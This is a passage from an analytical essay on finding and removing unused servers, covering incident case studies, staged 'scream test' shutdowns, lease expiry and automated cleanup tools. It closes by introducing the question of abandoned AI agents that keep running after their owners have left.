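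Recovery was slow because Atlassian knew how to restore one site but had no process for restoring hundreds. Its first method had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours per batch. The script had also deleted customers' contact details, so Atlassian could not easily tell many of them what had happened. It eventually restored every site and reported that most customers lost no more than five minutes of data.

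Atlassian was right that the old application was no longer needed. Its *p* was effectively zero, but the removal still caused a disaster because the script deleted the wrong things. The switch-off rule therefore needs another term for mistakes made during the removal. If such a mistake could cost the invented company $5 million, a saving of $10,000 justifies the attempt only if the chance of making it is below 0.2%, even when the server is certainly unused.

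Checking the list of identifiers would have prevented this error, whereas more investigation into who used the application would not. Atlassian blocked bulk deletions of sites until it could make changes, and committed to "soft deletes", which keep the data recoverable for a period. In November, a follow-up from Atlassian (2022) described a planned delay before site deletions and a cut in the number of services able to delete anything.

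### What happened at Knight Capital

Leaving old systems in place can be just as dangerous. On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a server ran code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

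The old code, called Power Peg, split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped the code once it had filled the original order. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

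Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to stop the trades, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code was still on those servers too, so they began to make the same mistake.

Knight is an example of *H*, the harm from keeping something unused. Storing the old code cost practically nothing, so a firm that looked only at that cost would never have removed it. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a loss each year would have meant an expected harm of $46,000 a year. The risk probably also grew over time. Power Peg became dangerous because Knight changed the systems around it, first in 2005 and again in 2012, when fewer people would have remembered how it worked.

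But Knight's case also shows the danger of careless changes. The servers were in active use, and only some of their code was obsolete. The trouble started when Knight tried to replace that code, and a hurried removal made it worse. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Atlassian needed a similar check of exactly what its change would affect.

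Both cases are famous because they were costly, so they can't show how often removing or keeping old systems goes wrong. Neither involved the mistake that administrators fear most, which is switching off a server that seemed unused but turned out to matter. Nally admits that Barclays made that mistake, but doesn't say how many outages it caused or what they cost. Barclays continued its program and removed more servers the following year, which suggests that the outages were tolerable.

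### When neglect is rational

Finding out which servers are probably unused also costs money, and the search may cost more than it saves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue more generally that when a decision is expensive to analyze, it can be sensible to analyze it once and keep the result until circumstances change. People who have forgotten the original reasons may still reasonably assume that there were some.

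Lawrence applies a similar argument to servers. Finding unused ones automatically takes several tools working together, so the cost is high and the effort can seem excessive. He writes that most organizations do not think their problem is big enough to justify the investment, especially if they believe a single manual clean-up would solve it. The history of two commercial products gives this some support. 1E's tool for measuring what servers used and did was not widely successful, and Schneider Electric, which bought a rival product, no longer made finding unused servers a main selling point.

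Whether the invented company should search depends heavily on the savings per server. If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, the company removes 66 of its 200 unused servers. Suppose the search takes two people a year and costs $240,000. At Uptime's $2,500 per server a year, the company saves $660,000 over four years, and the search is worthwhile. At the $636 that Barclays reported for 2013, it saves about $168,000, which is less than the search costs. These figures leave out *H*, and a company that worried about break-ins might search anyway.

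Small companies have a stronger case for leaving unused servers running. One with 50 servers, 10 of them unused, would remove about three at the same success rate. That would save $7,500 a year by Uptime's estimate or $1,900 by Barclays' figures, which could pay for a few days of someone's time but probably not for a set of tools. Removing virtual machines from a company's own hardware may save even less, because the host keeps running for its other virtual machines.

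But a company can only neglect the problem rationally if it knows roughly how big the problem is. In Uptime's 2014 survey, according to Lawrence, 24% of companies thought at least 10% of their servers were comatose. Uptime's consultants put the typical share at 20% and suspected that companies with lower estimates were complacent. Koomey and Taylor's figure of 25% also suggests that many were too optimistic. The weak market for tools doesn't show that neglect is rational, since split incentives would reduce sales even if the tools paid for themselves.

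Assuming that somebody had a good reason is also less justified for servers than for most decisions, because an unused server usually stays on without anyone deciding to keep it. There may have been an excellent reason to buy it that stopped applying years ago.

The argument is also much weaker after a search. The money spent on finding a server is gone whether or not the company removes it, so only the remaining work and the risk of a mistake should count against removing it. A company that pays for a list of probably unused servers and then leaves them all running saves nothing.

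Delaying the search can also make it more expensive. The company keeps paying for the unused servers, and its staff have fewer people to ask about them as the named owners leave or change jobs.

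## Switching servers off in stages

When a server has no known owner but might still be in use, many companies run a scream test. Staff disable the server in a way they can undo, then wait for complaints. If someone complains, staff restore the server and have found at least one of its users; otherwise, they remove it.

### How a reversible shutdown changes the decision

Suppose the invented company can restore a server within an hour of a complaint, so that a mistaken shutdown costs $5,000 instead of $250,000. After restoring the server, the company would have to keep paying for it, losing the $10,000 it would have saved over four years. If that lost saving counts as part of the mistake, the mistake costs $15,000 and the break-even *p* is 10,000 / 15,000, or 67%, compared with 4% for a permanent shutdown. If it doesn't count, the switch-off rule would approve switching off even a server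 that somebody certainly needs, because $5,000 is less than the $10,000 cost of keeping it.

In the earlier example, a single check flagged 220 servers, 40 of which were still in use. Removing all 220 at once would save $1.8 million but cause $10 million of outages. A scream test would save the same amount and cause only about $200,000 of disruption, provided that users of all 40 servers complained in time.

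In a scream test, the company also treats an owner's silence as consent to remove the server, whereas normally a server stays on if its owner ignores an email about it. Owners who are hoarding servers can still object, so a complaint doesn't prove that anyone needs the server.

A lack of complaints is good evidence that a server is unused only if users would notice the loss and report it. Removal is permanent, so after the test the company again faces a possible loss of $250,000 and a break-even *p* of 4%. If users of 36 of the 40 needed servers complain, the other four are among the 184 servers that drew no complaints. *p* is then about 2%, and the company should remove all 184. If users of only 20 needed servers complain, *p* is 10%, and the company should not remove the servers that drew no complaints.

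### Microsoft's four-week program

Microsoft's 2015 case study gives the fullest account of a scream test. The company's monitoring software collected processor, network and disk data every day and used fixed thresholds to sort servers into five categories: frozen, cold, warm, hot and on fire. Frozen and cold servers went into the test, but staff made exceptions for machines they expected to show little activity, such as disaster-recovery servers and the inactive members of clusters (groups of servers that back each other up).

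The test usually took four weeks, with one week for each stage:

1. A window at login asked the user to contact the IT department.
2. The server restarted every four hours.
3. Staff disabled all of its services, which made it unusable.
4. Staff asked for permission to decommission it.

Each stage was a group of settings in the company's directory software. Staff could start or reverse a stage by dragging a server from one group to another, so restoring a server took very little work. Once an owner responded, staff and the owner discussed whether to keep the server, move its work to a smaller one or retire it.

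In seven months Microsoft put 15,000 servers through this process and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days. It decommissioned 7,000 servers, moved more than 6,000 to its Azure cloud and reported avoiding more than $30 million a year in costs. If that sum covers both groups, it comes to about $2,300 per server, close to Uptime's estimate of $2,500.

With a 98% response rate, only about 300 of the 15,000 tested servers got no response. If the 7,000 decommissioned servers were among those tested, people had responded for at least 6,700 of them, so a lack of response can explain very few of the shutdowns. The test seems to have worked mainly by getting people to answer, and many of them must then have agreed to give up the server or move its work elsewhere.

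The case study does not report when people responded. If most of them called after seeing the login notice, the restarts and disabled services added little. The study also does not report how many servers staff removed by mistake. Microsoft was promoting Azure, so it had reason to present the program favorably.

In Microsoft's *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management* (2025), Pete Apple, an engineer who helped develop the test, recalls that the team expected to find a small number of unused machines but found that about 15% were unused. The 2015 case study reports that the program cut the number of servers by 15%, so the two figures may describe the same result. Koomey and Taylor estimated that 25% of servers were unused at companies that had not yet removed unused ones.

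Brent Burtness, who led the work in one of Microsoft's finance groups, remembers a cruder method: "we essentially just turned them off." His group may have skipped the early stages, or he may have been simplifying. Microsoft now relies mostly on cloud tools and reviews every six months.

### Simpler and slower versions

Staff at TD Bank skipped the warnings. According to Heslin, they unplugged a server's network cable, waited to see who called to report it down, and investigated from there. Guy Pattison, who worked in data center management at the bank, told Uptime's 2013 symposium that they did this when they believed a server was not live but couldn't find its owner. Unplugging the cable or plugging it back in takes seconds, and the server keeps running throughout. But any users lose the service without notice, so the method suits servers that staff already have good reason to think are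 unused.

Hess, a system administrator writing for the software company Red Hat, describes a 30-day process at his last two employers. Companies typically notify the people concerned and make a complete backup, he writes. They then disconnect the server from the network but leave it running for two weeks. Next, they switch it off and leave it in its rack for another two weeks before removing it. Hess often had to reverse a shutdown so that somebody could recover files.

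*Vulnerability Management* (2024), a security practitioner's blog post, extends Microsoft's approach to six weeks, with two weeks each of login notices, daily restarts and complete shutdown. The cable company Comcast takes more steps before it disconnects a machine, according to *Proactive Asset Decommissioning in Critical Facilities to Accelerate Energy Management and Sustainability* (Gala and Chatha, 2021). Staff search for an owner, inspect the machine, look for patterns in its power use and network traffic, and get approval for the change. They then alert the service desks and monitoring teams, disable the network connection and wait 30 days.

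The online retailer Zalando added a scream test after an accident. *Tale of 'metadpata'* (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024) describes how a one-letter typing error in November 2022 caused an automated tool to treat all of the company's cloud accounts as marked for closure. The tool deleted the records that direct customers to the shop's servers, which took the shop offline for a few hours. Zalando now blocks network access to an account for a week before deleting it. If the tool chose the wrong accounts again, the block could still cause an outage, but staff could lift it without rebuilding anything.

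The table compares how long a server or account is unavailable in each version. The last column gives the chance that a job that runs once every 91 days is due during the outage.

| Version | Before the outage | Outage before removal | Chance of interrupting a quarterly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | None described | One week | 8% |
| Microsoft, 2015 | One week of login notices, one of restarts | Two weeks, if services stay disabled in the fourth stage | 15% |
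| *Vulnerability Management* | Two weeks of login notices, two of restarts | Two weeks | 15% |
| Hess | Notices and a backup | Four weeks | 31% |
| Comcast | Search for an owner, messages to support teams | 30 days | 33% |

### Jobs that run too rarely

As the table shows, all of these tests would miss most quarterly jobs. A 14-day shutdown would catch one about 15% of the time, but Manifestly's *Server Decommissioning Checklist* recommends leaving a server off for at least 14 days and says that a quarterly job will fail and be noticed in that time.

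If each of the invented company's 40 needed servers only ran a quarterly job, disabling services for two weeks would expose about six of them. The other 34 would be among 214 silent servers, so *p* would be 16%, barely lower than the 18% before the test. The company would have learned almost nothing from a lot of work, but its staff might now feel confident enough to remove the servers.

As with monitoring, the easiest remedy is to time the shutdown well. v-wiki, a site for IT practitioners, suggests keeping a server off over the end of a month if it may have had a financial or reporting use. Keeping it off over the end of a quarter would reveal more of these uses.

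The company could also leave the server switched off for 91 days before removing it. At Uptime's rate of $2,500 a year, that costs less than about $625, since the server uses no electricity while it is off. Waiting a year to see whether a server runs an annual job is harder to justify for every server, so staff should look for a record of such jobs first. Microsoft found many development and test machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year. It scheduled them to run only then, which brought most of the saving without removing any machines.

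### Backup systems that hide the loss

Users may not notice that a server is off if another system does its job. This can happen with name servers, which translate names into network addresses. A primary name server holds the master copy of an organization's names, and secondary servers keep copies. If the primary stops working, the secondaries continue to answer from their copies until these expire. Barr (1996), in *Common DNS Operational and Configuration Errors*, suggests an expiry time of two to four weeks. If staff disabled the primary for two weeks, received no complaints and wiped it, the names could stop working days later.

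Software licences can take far longer to fail. Many companies run a server that activates Windows on their other computers. According to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, each activation lasts 180 days, and computers try to renew it every seven days. If a company switches off the activation server, computers that have been renewing on schedule will stay activated for at least another 173 days. Their users would not complain during a two-week scream test, though somebody setting up a new computer in that time might notice the problem.

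In both cases, failed connections appear long before anyone complains. The computers start failing to renew their Windows activation within a week, and secondary name servers usually check the primary several times a day. Staff can therefore watch for repeated attempts to reach the disabled server, ignoring those from backup and monitoring programs, and investigate them as they would a complaint.

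This does not work for a standby server, because nothing tries to reach it until an emergency. The company should exempt the standby servers it knows about, as Microsoft did.

### Users who do not know whom to call

A user who notices the loss may not report it to anyone who knows about the test. *Datacenter Cloudwatt*, a possibly embellished story on the humor site The Daily WTF, describes a bank that had copied an old server to a virtual machine. Staff switched off the original and taped a "DECOMMISSIONED" sign to it, but somebody turned it back on at the start of each month.

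The person responsible worked in the data center and needed a folder that the copying process had missed for his monthly report. He had seen the sign, but half the machines in the room had carried similar signs for years. He did not read emails sent to long mailing lists, and he did not file support tickets because he did not trust whoever might pick them up. The IT team identified him only after they hid the server and he reported it stolen.

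Login notices reach people when they use a server, so they probably work better than mass emails. But people who open a web page or receive a report from the server without logging in to the machine itself will never see them. Comcast's messages to service desks help with this, because the person who answers a complaint about a missing report can connect it with the test. Staff should also check whether anyone has switched a disabled server back on, since that suggests someone still needs it.

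Outside customers may have even less idea whom to contact. Cockroach Labs' *True Tales of Survival* (2024) describes how engineers closing a data center found a server under a desk that had apparently been running there for 20 years. They spent almost a year trying to learn what it did. When they had to leave the building, they unplugged it, and a customer emailed to complain that his website had stopped working. The company moved the server to its new data center and plugged it in again. Unplugging the server revealed what it did only because the customer knew where to write.

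Switching servers off in smaller batches would also make it easier to match each complaint to a server. *Product at the end of its life cycle?*, a manager's blog post, reports that his team ran more than 3,000 applications and services, most of them with no known owner, and switched off 1,000 at once without getting any complaints. Later rounds, with the easy cases gone, did bring complaints, and the team became more selective. The first round was lucky, and people whose first attempt went badly may be less willing to write about it.

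### Old machines that do not restart

A shutdown is reversible only if the server works when it is restarted. A physical server that has run for years may have a worn disk or power supply that fails during a restart. An administrator may also have changed a setting while the server was running without saving it, so the server starts but no longer works properly.

Suppose a needed server at the invented company has a 10% chance of failing to restart, and nobody knows how to rebuild it, so the outage would cost $400,000. The expected loss from a mistaken shutdown then rises from $5,000 to about $44,500. Microsoft's second stage, which restarts a server 42 times in a week, would be a poor choice for such a machine.

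Disconnecting the server from the network first avoids most of this risk, because the server keeps running while staff wait for complaints. They still have to turn it off eventually, but by then they have some evidence that nobody needs it. A complete backup helps too, especially if staff have checked that they can restore it on another machine. v-wiki recommends stopping the service for about an hour, then restarting the whole server during the day, and disabling it for longer only after that. If the restart reveals a problem, the people who can fix it are at work.

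### What remains after the power is off

Switching off the power is a small part of decommissioning. Uptime estimates that electricity is a fifth of a server's yearly cost. If staff turn the server off and do nothing else, the company may keep paying the other 80% for licences and maintenance.

Staff should destroy the data last, because some complaints arrive late. v-wiki advises archiving it and documenting the server's settings first. Auditors may also want the data. Zell (2026), in *Don’t be Caught Unawares*, warns that an auditor who examines a company's controls over a period can ask for evidence from a system the company retired during that period. Someone should set a date for deleting the archive, or nobody will dare to remove it either.

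Staff also have to reclaim the server's network address and delete the names and firewall rules that refer to it. Barr notes that people forget to delete a machine's aliases, the extra names that point to it. A leftover firewall rule can be more serious, because if staff give the old address to a new server, the rule may let in traffic that nobody meant to allow.

The server's credentials can also remain valid after it is gone. Programs often log in to other systems through service accounts, and an intruder who gets the password may still be able to use such an account. Manifestly recommends disabling these accounts and the server's own directory entry at once, but waiting 30 days before deleting them in case somebody needs the server back.

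Under the same checklist, staff uninstall monitoring, backup and security programs, because suppliers may keep charging for them. The company also needs to cancel or reuse the server's other licences and end its maintenance contract.

For a physical server, staff then disconnect the power and storage, remove the machine from the rack, destroy the data on its drives and send the machine for resale or recycling. For a virtual machine, they delete its disks and old backups, because these take up storage even when the machine is off.

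The record should change last, after somebody has confirmed that the machine is gone. Dartmouth College's written procedure, *Decommissioning, Relocating, or Repurposing Servers in the Data Center*, has staff attach a red tag to the server with the decommissioning date and work ticket number. Anyone who finds the machine later can look up what has happened to it, which the sign in the bank's data center did not allow.

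### Why the work stops halfway

These tasks usually belong to different teams, and nobody complains if one of them is late. Suppose the invented company has six tasks left for each server it switches off: data, addresses, credentials, licences, hardware and the record. If teams complete each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company finishes all six for only 53 of every 100 servers.

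Dell, which managed more than 120,000 servers, found that its manual process for removing a server took an average of 64 days. A change-management team reviewed requests once a week and allowed shutdowns only in certain periods, so some owners waited weeks or months even to begin. Storage, network, security and engineering staff then had to do their parts. When they left the work unfinished, somebody sometimes switched the server back on after it had lost its link to any application, which left it running with no obvious owner.

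Comcast had similar trouble at the end of the process. Gala and Chatha report backlogs in reclaiming addresses, removing firewall rules and taking machines out of racks, which were the riskiest and slowest tasks. The people responsible for these tasks also installed new equipment, and new projects tended to come first. Staff were even less likely to remove servers at unstaffed remote sites, because each removal needed a visit.

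The company also found servers still in the racks that its records listed as "decommissioned". This error is particularly bad because anyone searching the records for unused servers will skip these machines.

Comcast no longer lets staff mark a server as decommissioned, or remove its link to an application, without a valid decommissioning request, so a responsible team stays on record for the server until the work is done. Some slow tasks now run separately with advance approval so that they do not hold up the rest. Reports group servers by remote site so that staff can deal with several in one visit.

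Comcast had removed more than 12,000 servers by 2021, but only hundreds of them were abandoned. Most of the reduction therefore came from finishing ordinary removals, and the 30-day scream test accounted for a small share.

Dell automated its approvals and much of the technical work, which cut the time by about 90%. A server can now be off within 24 hours of a request. That speed is useful when the owner has asked for the removal, but the company still has to leave time for complaints when nobody knows who the owner is.

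## Keeping unused servers from accumulating again

A clean-up removes the servers that are unused at the time, but projects keep ending and owners keep leaving, so others soon take their place. In the long run, the average number depends on two quantities:

*unused servers* = *servers falling out of use each year* × *years each one waits for removal*

By Little's law, a result from the study of queues, the average number of unused servers equals the number that fall out of use each year multiplied by the average time, in years, before they are switched off. If 80 of the invented company's servers fall out of use each year and each stays on for another 2.5 years, the company has 200 unused servers at any time. If that delay drops to six months, it has 40. At Uptime's estimate of $2,500 per server a year, the yearly waste falls from $500,000 to $100,000.

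A single clean-up changes neither quantity. Suppose the invented company removes all 200 servers in one week and then returns to its old habits. It will have 80 unused servers after a year, 160 after two and 200 again after two and a half. Removing only 66, as in the five-step example, also lowers the number for two and a half years at most, because by then the company will have removed the other 134 in the ordinary way and newer ones will have replaced all 200.

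Unused servers may have accumulated again at the four facilities where the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8%. Koomey and Taylor measured the facilities again after one year but published no later measurements, so nobody outside knows whether the share stayed low.

The formula also shows why the number of removals is a poor measure of success. Once the number of unused servers is stable, the hypothetical company removes 80 a year whether each one sat unused for six months or two and a half years.

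### Companies that kept finding more

The best-known removal totals come from Uptime's Server Roundup, the contest that Barclays and AOL won. Several companies reported large numbers more than once.

| Company | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | 9,484 (under six months, to early 2012) | 8,253 (2012) |
| Barclays | 5,515 (2012) | 9,124 (2013) |
| Sun Life | 387 (2012) | 441 (2013) |

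The first AOL figure comes from *AOL Retires 9,500 Servers in Uptime Roundup* (Miller, 2012). AOL's second figure and the other earlier counts come from Heslin, and the 2013 counts come from a blog post by the equipment maker Cisco. Heslin also reports that TD Bank removed 2,941 servers in five years, about 588 a year. The bank removed 513 in 2012, so it had not run out of unused servers.

These totals include obsolete machines as well as unused ones. A company that replaces a working server with a faster model can count the old one, even if it was in use until then. Miller notes that large internet companies routinely replace servers this way. AOL's first total was 26% of its servers. AOL's two counts may also overlap, since the first continued into 2012.

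Reports of the contest's figures also conflict. Miller reports that NBCUniversal removed 284 servers, about 7.4% of its total, while Heslin gives 1,090 machines and 29% for what seems to be the same entry. The totals are decent evidence that removing servers was a continuing job at these companies, but they can't show how quickly unused servers came back. The rise at Barclays may only mean that its program grew.

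### Requiring a purpose and an owner at purchase

The first quantity in the formula is the harder one to change, because a company can't stop its projects from ending, but it can avoid buying servers that nobody needs. At Sun Life, all new hardware goes through the data center operations group. Alonzi told Uptime's 2013 symposium that his group makes sure each machine belongs to a project and hasn't arrived because "the vendor was having a fire sale," though it doesn't choose what to buy. The group also questions purchases more closely when they aren't for a new project or growth.

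A purchase check helps less with servers that were needed when the company bought them. The form may give the right owner and purpose at that time, but the owner's name will often be out of date by the time the server falls out of use and the company needs to know who owns it.

Many cloud servers also have no purchase to check, because software creates them automatically, often through shared accounts. A company can set the software to reject any request for a server without an owner label, but engineers may then enter any label it accepts. The company may then have to infer the real owner from work records, as Gilat and colleagues do.

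When someone leaves CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, their shared cloud projects pass automatically to their supervisor, according to CERN's *Project lifecycle*. CERN leaves their personal project unchanged for three months, then stops its machines, and deletes them three months after that. The transfer ensures that each shared project has a current owner, although the supervisor may not know what the machines do. It doesn't help when an owner stays at CERN but loses interest in a project.

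### Charging people for what they hold

Charging each department for its servers addresses the split incentive, because the person who can give up a server then gains by doing so. Cloud computing is a rough test of this approach, since customers pay for what they keep running.

Estimates of wasted cloud spending have barely fallen in five years, from 30% to 29%, according to a survey by Flexera (2026), which sells software for managing technology costs. By 2026, 63% of the organizations had a team for managing cloud costs. The waste figures are weak evidence, however. TechInformed explains that they are the 753 respondents' own estimates of spending that was avoidable or brought no useful value, so they can include oversized servers as well as unused ones. The survey also does not show how much people would waste if the cloud were free to them.

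Charging for servers may not work because the bill goes to the company and not the person using the server. Even if it goes to the right department, the amount may be too small to matter. A sales department with a budget of $5 million would save 0.05% of it by giving up one server, at Uptime's figure of $2,500 a year. Its manager may reasonably decide that the saving isn't worth the time, especially if finance would take it out of next year's budget.

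Charging also relies on the ownership records it is supposed to improve. According to the software vendor Acceldata, Netflix had trouble showing trends over time in its dashboard of data costs, partly because the data changed owners. If the invented company charges marketing for a server that sales operations uses, marketing has a reason to complain but can't tell whether the server is needed.

### Asking again every six months

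By Microsoft's account, its engineers at first expected to clear out unused servers only once, when they moved to the cloud. The company now reviews its machines about every six months. Staff ask whether each physical server still needs to stay on the company's premises, who still uses each virtual machine, and whether they can shut it down or move it.

Microsoft puts the saving at 15% to 20% of computing costs, depending on the part of the company. In a pilot, one finance group removed 233 cloud resources and saved more than $15,000 a month, or about $770 a year for each resource. That is closer to what Barclays reported per server than to Uptime's estimate. The 15% to 20% is harder to interpret because Microsoft also moved work to smaller machines and switched others off between busy periods, and it doesn't separate the effect of the reviews. Microsoft also sells the cloud service that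 it credits with making the reviews easy.

If a six-monthly review caught every unused server, each would run unused for three months on average, and the invented company would have only 20 of them at a time. But if each of the five steps works 80% of the time, a review catches only 33%, and the rest stay on until at least the next one. The average then rises to about 15 months, which leaves 102 unused servers. The true number would probably be higher, because each review is likely to miss the same servers as the one before.

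Owners may also approve everything without checking, as IRS staff did when they certified for years that they still had equipment the agency had disposed of. This gets more tempting as the review succeeds, because fewer unused servers remain. If the invented company has 800 servers in use and 40 unused, "keep it" is the right answer 95% of the time, so an owner who has correctly kept 19 servers has little reason to investigate the next one.

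Asking developers about fewer servers should help. Microsoft runs automated queries over its cloud resources and sends developers a task for each resource that needs attention, with a link to the page where they can remove it. A developer who receives three tasks can look into them properly, which is hard to do with a spreadsheet of 300 machines. But the queries have to pick out the right machines, and they will have the same weaknesses as any other check based on activity.

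### Expiry dates

A server whose owner ignores a review normally stays on. With an expiry date, it instead shuts down on a set day unless somebody renews it. A server whose owner has left, forgotten it or lost interest will therefore stop without staff having to prove that nobody needs it.

The reversal also makes the preference for inaction work in the company's favor. The administrator doesn't have to decide to switch off a particular machine and risk blame for a mistake, because the owner was warned and let the date pass. Whoever introduced the rule may still have to defend it.

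CERN (2018) introduced expiry dates for virtual machines in personal projects, which let each user run up to five machines for tests and training. Users often created machines for a course and forgot them. The cloud had more than 3,000 users, and personal projects had grown by 1,200 processor cores in a year. CERN considered cutting everyone's allowance but decided against it because some tests need several machines at once.

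Each machine now gets a 180-day lease, according to CERN's *VM Expiration*. Its owner receives several reminders, starting 30 days before the lease ends, and can extend it by another 180 days with one click, any number of times. If the owner does nothing, CERN's software shuts the machine down and locks it. In the procedure described in 2018, the software deleted the machine a week later.

CERN's slides report that expiry removed 1,000 unused machines and freed 3,000 cores, equal to two and a half years of growth at the earlier rate. The slides do not explain how CERN knew the machines were unused. If CERN counted every machine that nobody renewed, the total could include a few that somebody still wanted.

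Some users tried to get around the rule. CERN's software looks for machines whose owners have deleted the expiry date or moved it far into the future, and restores a reasonable one. It can't do much about owners who renew without thinking. MetaCentrum's *Virtual Machine Expiration* describes a similar arrangement at a Czech research cloud, where an owner cancels the scheduled shutdown to show continued interest and the system later schedules another. In both systems, an owner can renew a machine that nobody uses.

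These reflex renewals can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the invented company adopts 180-day leases and has no other way of removing unused servers. On average, a server falls out of use halfway through its lease, so without renewals it runs for another 90 days. Each unnecessary renewal adds 180 days. If owners renew a share *r* of the expiring leases on unused servers, an unused server runs for an average of 90 + 180 × *r* / (1 − *r*) days.

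| Unused servers renewed at each expiry | Average wait | Unused servers at any time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 20 |
| 25% | 150 days | 33 |
| 50% | 270 days | 59 |
| 80% | 810 days | 178 |

At 80%, the company is almost back where it started. It could make renewal a little harder, for example by asking what the server is for or by requiring a second person's approval after the third renewal. But the owners of the 800 servers in use would also have to answer every extra question twice a year.

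Expiry dates can also shut down something people still need. In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system then set a one-year term by default and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent notices only for deletions that a customer had requested.

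UniSuper lost service on May 2, 2024, and did not fully restore it until May 15, according to TechSpot. Backups that the deletion had not touched helped it recover. Google has since retired the tool, checked its other private clouds for the same fault and changed the behavior that led to the deletion.

Nobody at UniSuper or Google had knowingly chosen an expiry date, so nobody knew to renew it. CERN's procedure would have caught this kind of error at at least two points, because it sends reminders and stops a machine before deleting it. But someone away for six weeks could miss every reminder and return to find the machine gone. A one-week shutdown would also fail to reveal most quarterly jobs, since few would be due that week, so CERN relies mainly on its emails reaching someone.

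CERN limits the possible damage by applying the rule only to personal projects, where users are not supposed to run production services. A company could similarly shut down test machines automatically but set a review date for servers that customers or payroll depend on.

### Letting software do the removing

Expiry dates apply to every machine, whether or not it appears to be in use. Several large technology companies have instead built software that looks for unused resources and removes them.

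Netflix's Janitor Monkey, an early example of automated cleanup, scanned the company's resources in Amazon's cloud, marked those that met a rule for disuse, and emailed their owners. One rule covered storage volumes that had not been attached to a server for 30 days. According to Computerworld, the program deleted a marked resource after two days unless its owner flagged it as an exception. Netflix's engineers reported that it had deleted more than 5,000 resources in a year. That total includes storage and backup copies as well as virtual machines, and the engineers did not report how many deletions were mistakes.

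Two days is much shorter than the weeks a scream test usually takes. Such a short period was probably safe for Netflix's servers because the company also ran Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts servers down at random to check that the service survives. Most companies have not designed their applications to keep running when servers shut down at random.

Netflix later replaced Janitor Monkey with Swabbie, which rechecks each resource just before deleting it in case somebody has started using it again. Netflix uses Swabbie for machine images, storage snapshots and groups of servers. Other companies could use Janitor Monkey for free, but Netflix no longer maintains it and warns that questions about it may go unanswered. A company that installed it and forgot about it could now have an unmaintained program with permission to delete things, so clean-up software needs an owner too.

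*Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021) describes a Google tool that began as a prototype for cleaning up the company's own cloud projects, which are containers for servers, data and other resources. The tool uses machine learning to rank an organization's projects by their activity, including network traffic, logins and billing. It recommends deleting those with little use, but people make the decision. It also identifies busy projects that have no active owner, so that somebody can take them over before people forget what they are for.

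After testing the tool, the French retailer Decathlon deleted 775 projects, "and no one complained!" Google keeps a deleted project for 30 days, during which customers can restore most of it, but not necessarily everything. Melnyk and Inamov give no error rate, but they mention that an activity check would misclassify a project that exists only to hold a login credential, because such a project is inactive by design.

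The tool is still available. According to Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* documentation, it now ranks abandoned projects by the most serious security problem found in each and estimates the money and carbon emissions that deleting them would save. The security ranking gives customers some idea of *H*, the expected harm from leaving something on.

Meta has gone furthest in removing things without waiting for permission. Its Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF) deletes unused code and data. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes how it treats a type of data, such as a database table:

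1. SCARF searches Meta's code for references to the data and counts how often programs read it, ignoring backups.
2. If it finds neither references nor use, it sends the responsible team a ticket announcing the deletion.
3. After a set time, it blocks all reading and writing, so that anything that still needs the data fails while the data still exists.
4. If no problem appears, it deletes the data.

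Engineers can object, but SCARF does not wait for them to acknowledge the ticket. Like an expiry date, it defaults to removal, although it first looks for evidence of use. It runs every day, so most of the delay before removal comes from the notice and blocking periods. In one year it removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems.

Code removal works differently because engineers usually review each change. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that SCARF had deleted more than 100 million lines in five years, through over 370,000 proposed changes. The abstract of the conference paper *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) seems to give 104 million lines as the total for the last year alone, but two of Meta's posts give five years, so the abstract is probably imprecise.

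An early version of SCARF looked for code that nothing else referred to, so it missed groups of dead programs that referred to one another, much like the three abandoned servers that keep exchanging data. When Meta's engineers switched to analyzing all the links together, the amount of dead code removed from one of the company's largest collections rose by nearly 50%.

SCARF sometimes deletes code wrongly, and some of these deletions have reached the live service, though Meta does not report how many or what effects they had. SCARF also keeps some useless things because it is cautious. For example, it will not delete a table mentioned in an engineer's script, even if nobody runs the script any more. Engineers can override such signals, and sometimes they have to make a judgment that measurements can't settle. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) gives the example of a retired product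 that still receives one request a day, and calls the timing of its removal a business decision.

Most companies would find it harder to do this with servers. Meta wrote most of the code that uses its data and can search it, but an ordinary company runs purchased software whose connections it can't inspect. Outside customers may also rely on a server without appearing in any of the company's files. The company could still copy the sequence of a notice, a reversible block and then removal, which would be a scream test that starts automatically when a server appears inactive. It would have to exempt its standby servers and allow far longer than Netflix's two days. If detection took three months and the notice and block another three, each unused server would remain for six months, and the invented company would have about 40 of them at any time.

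## Whether an abandoned AI agent would be left running after someone noticed it

AI agents, like servers, can keep running after the people responsible for them have gone. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions through tools and accounts with little step-by-step direction. It is abandoned if it can still run but nobody directs it or answers for it. At the invented company, for example, a purchasing clerk might build an agent that reads suppliers' emails every morning and updates a price list, then leave without telling anyone about it.

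Someone may later notice the agent in a log, on a bill or because it makes a mistake. No one appears to have published data on how often people then leave such an agent running. The best available guide is how people treat unused servers, adjusted for how agents differ.

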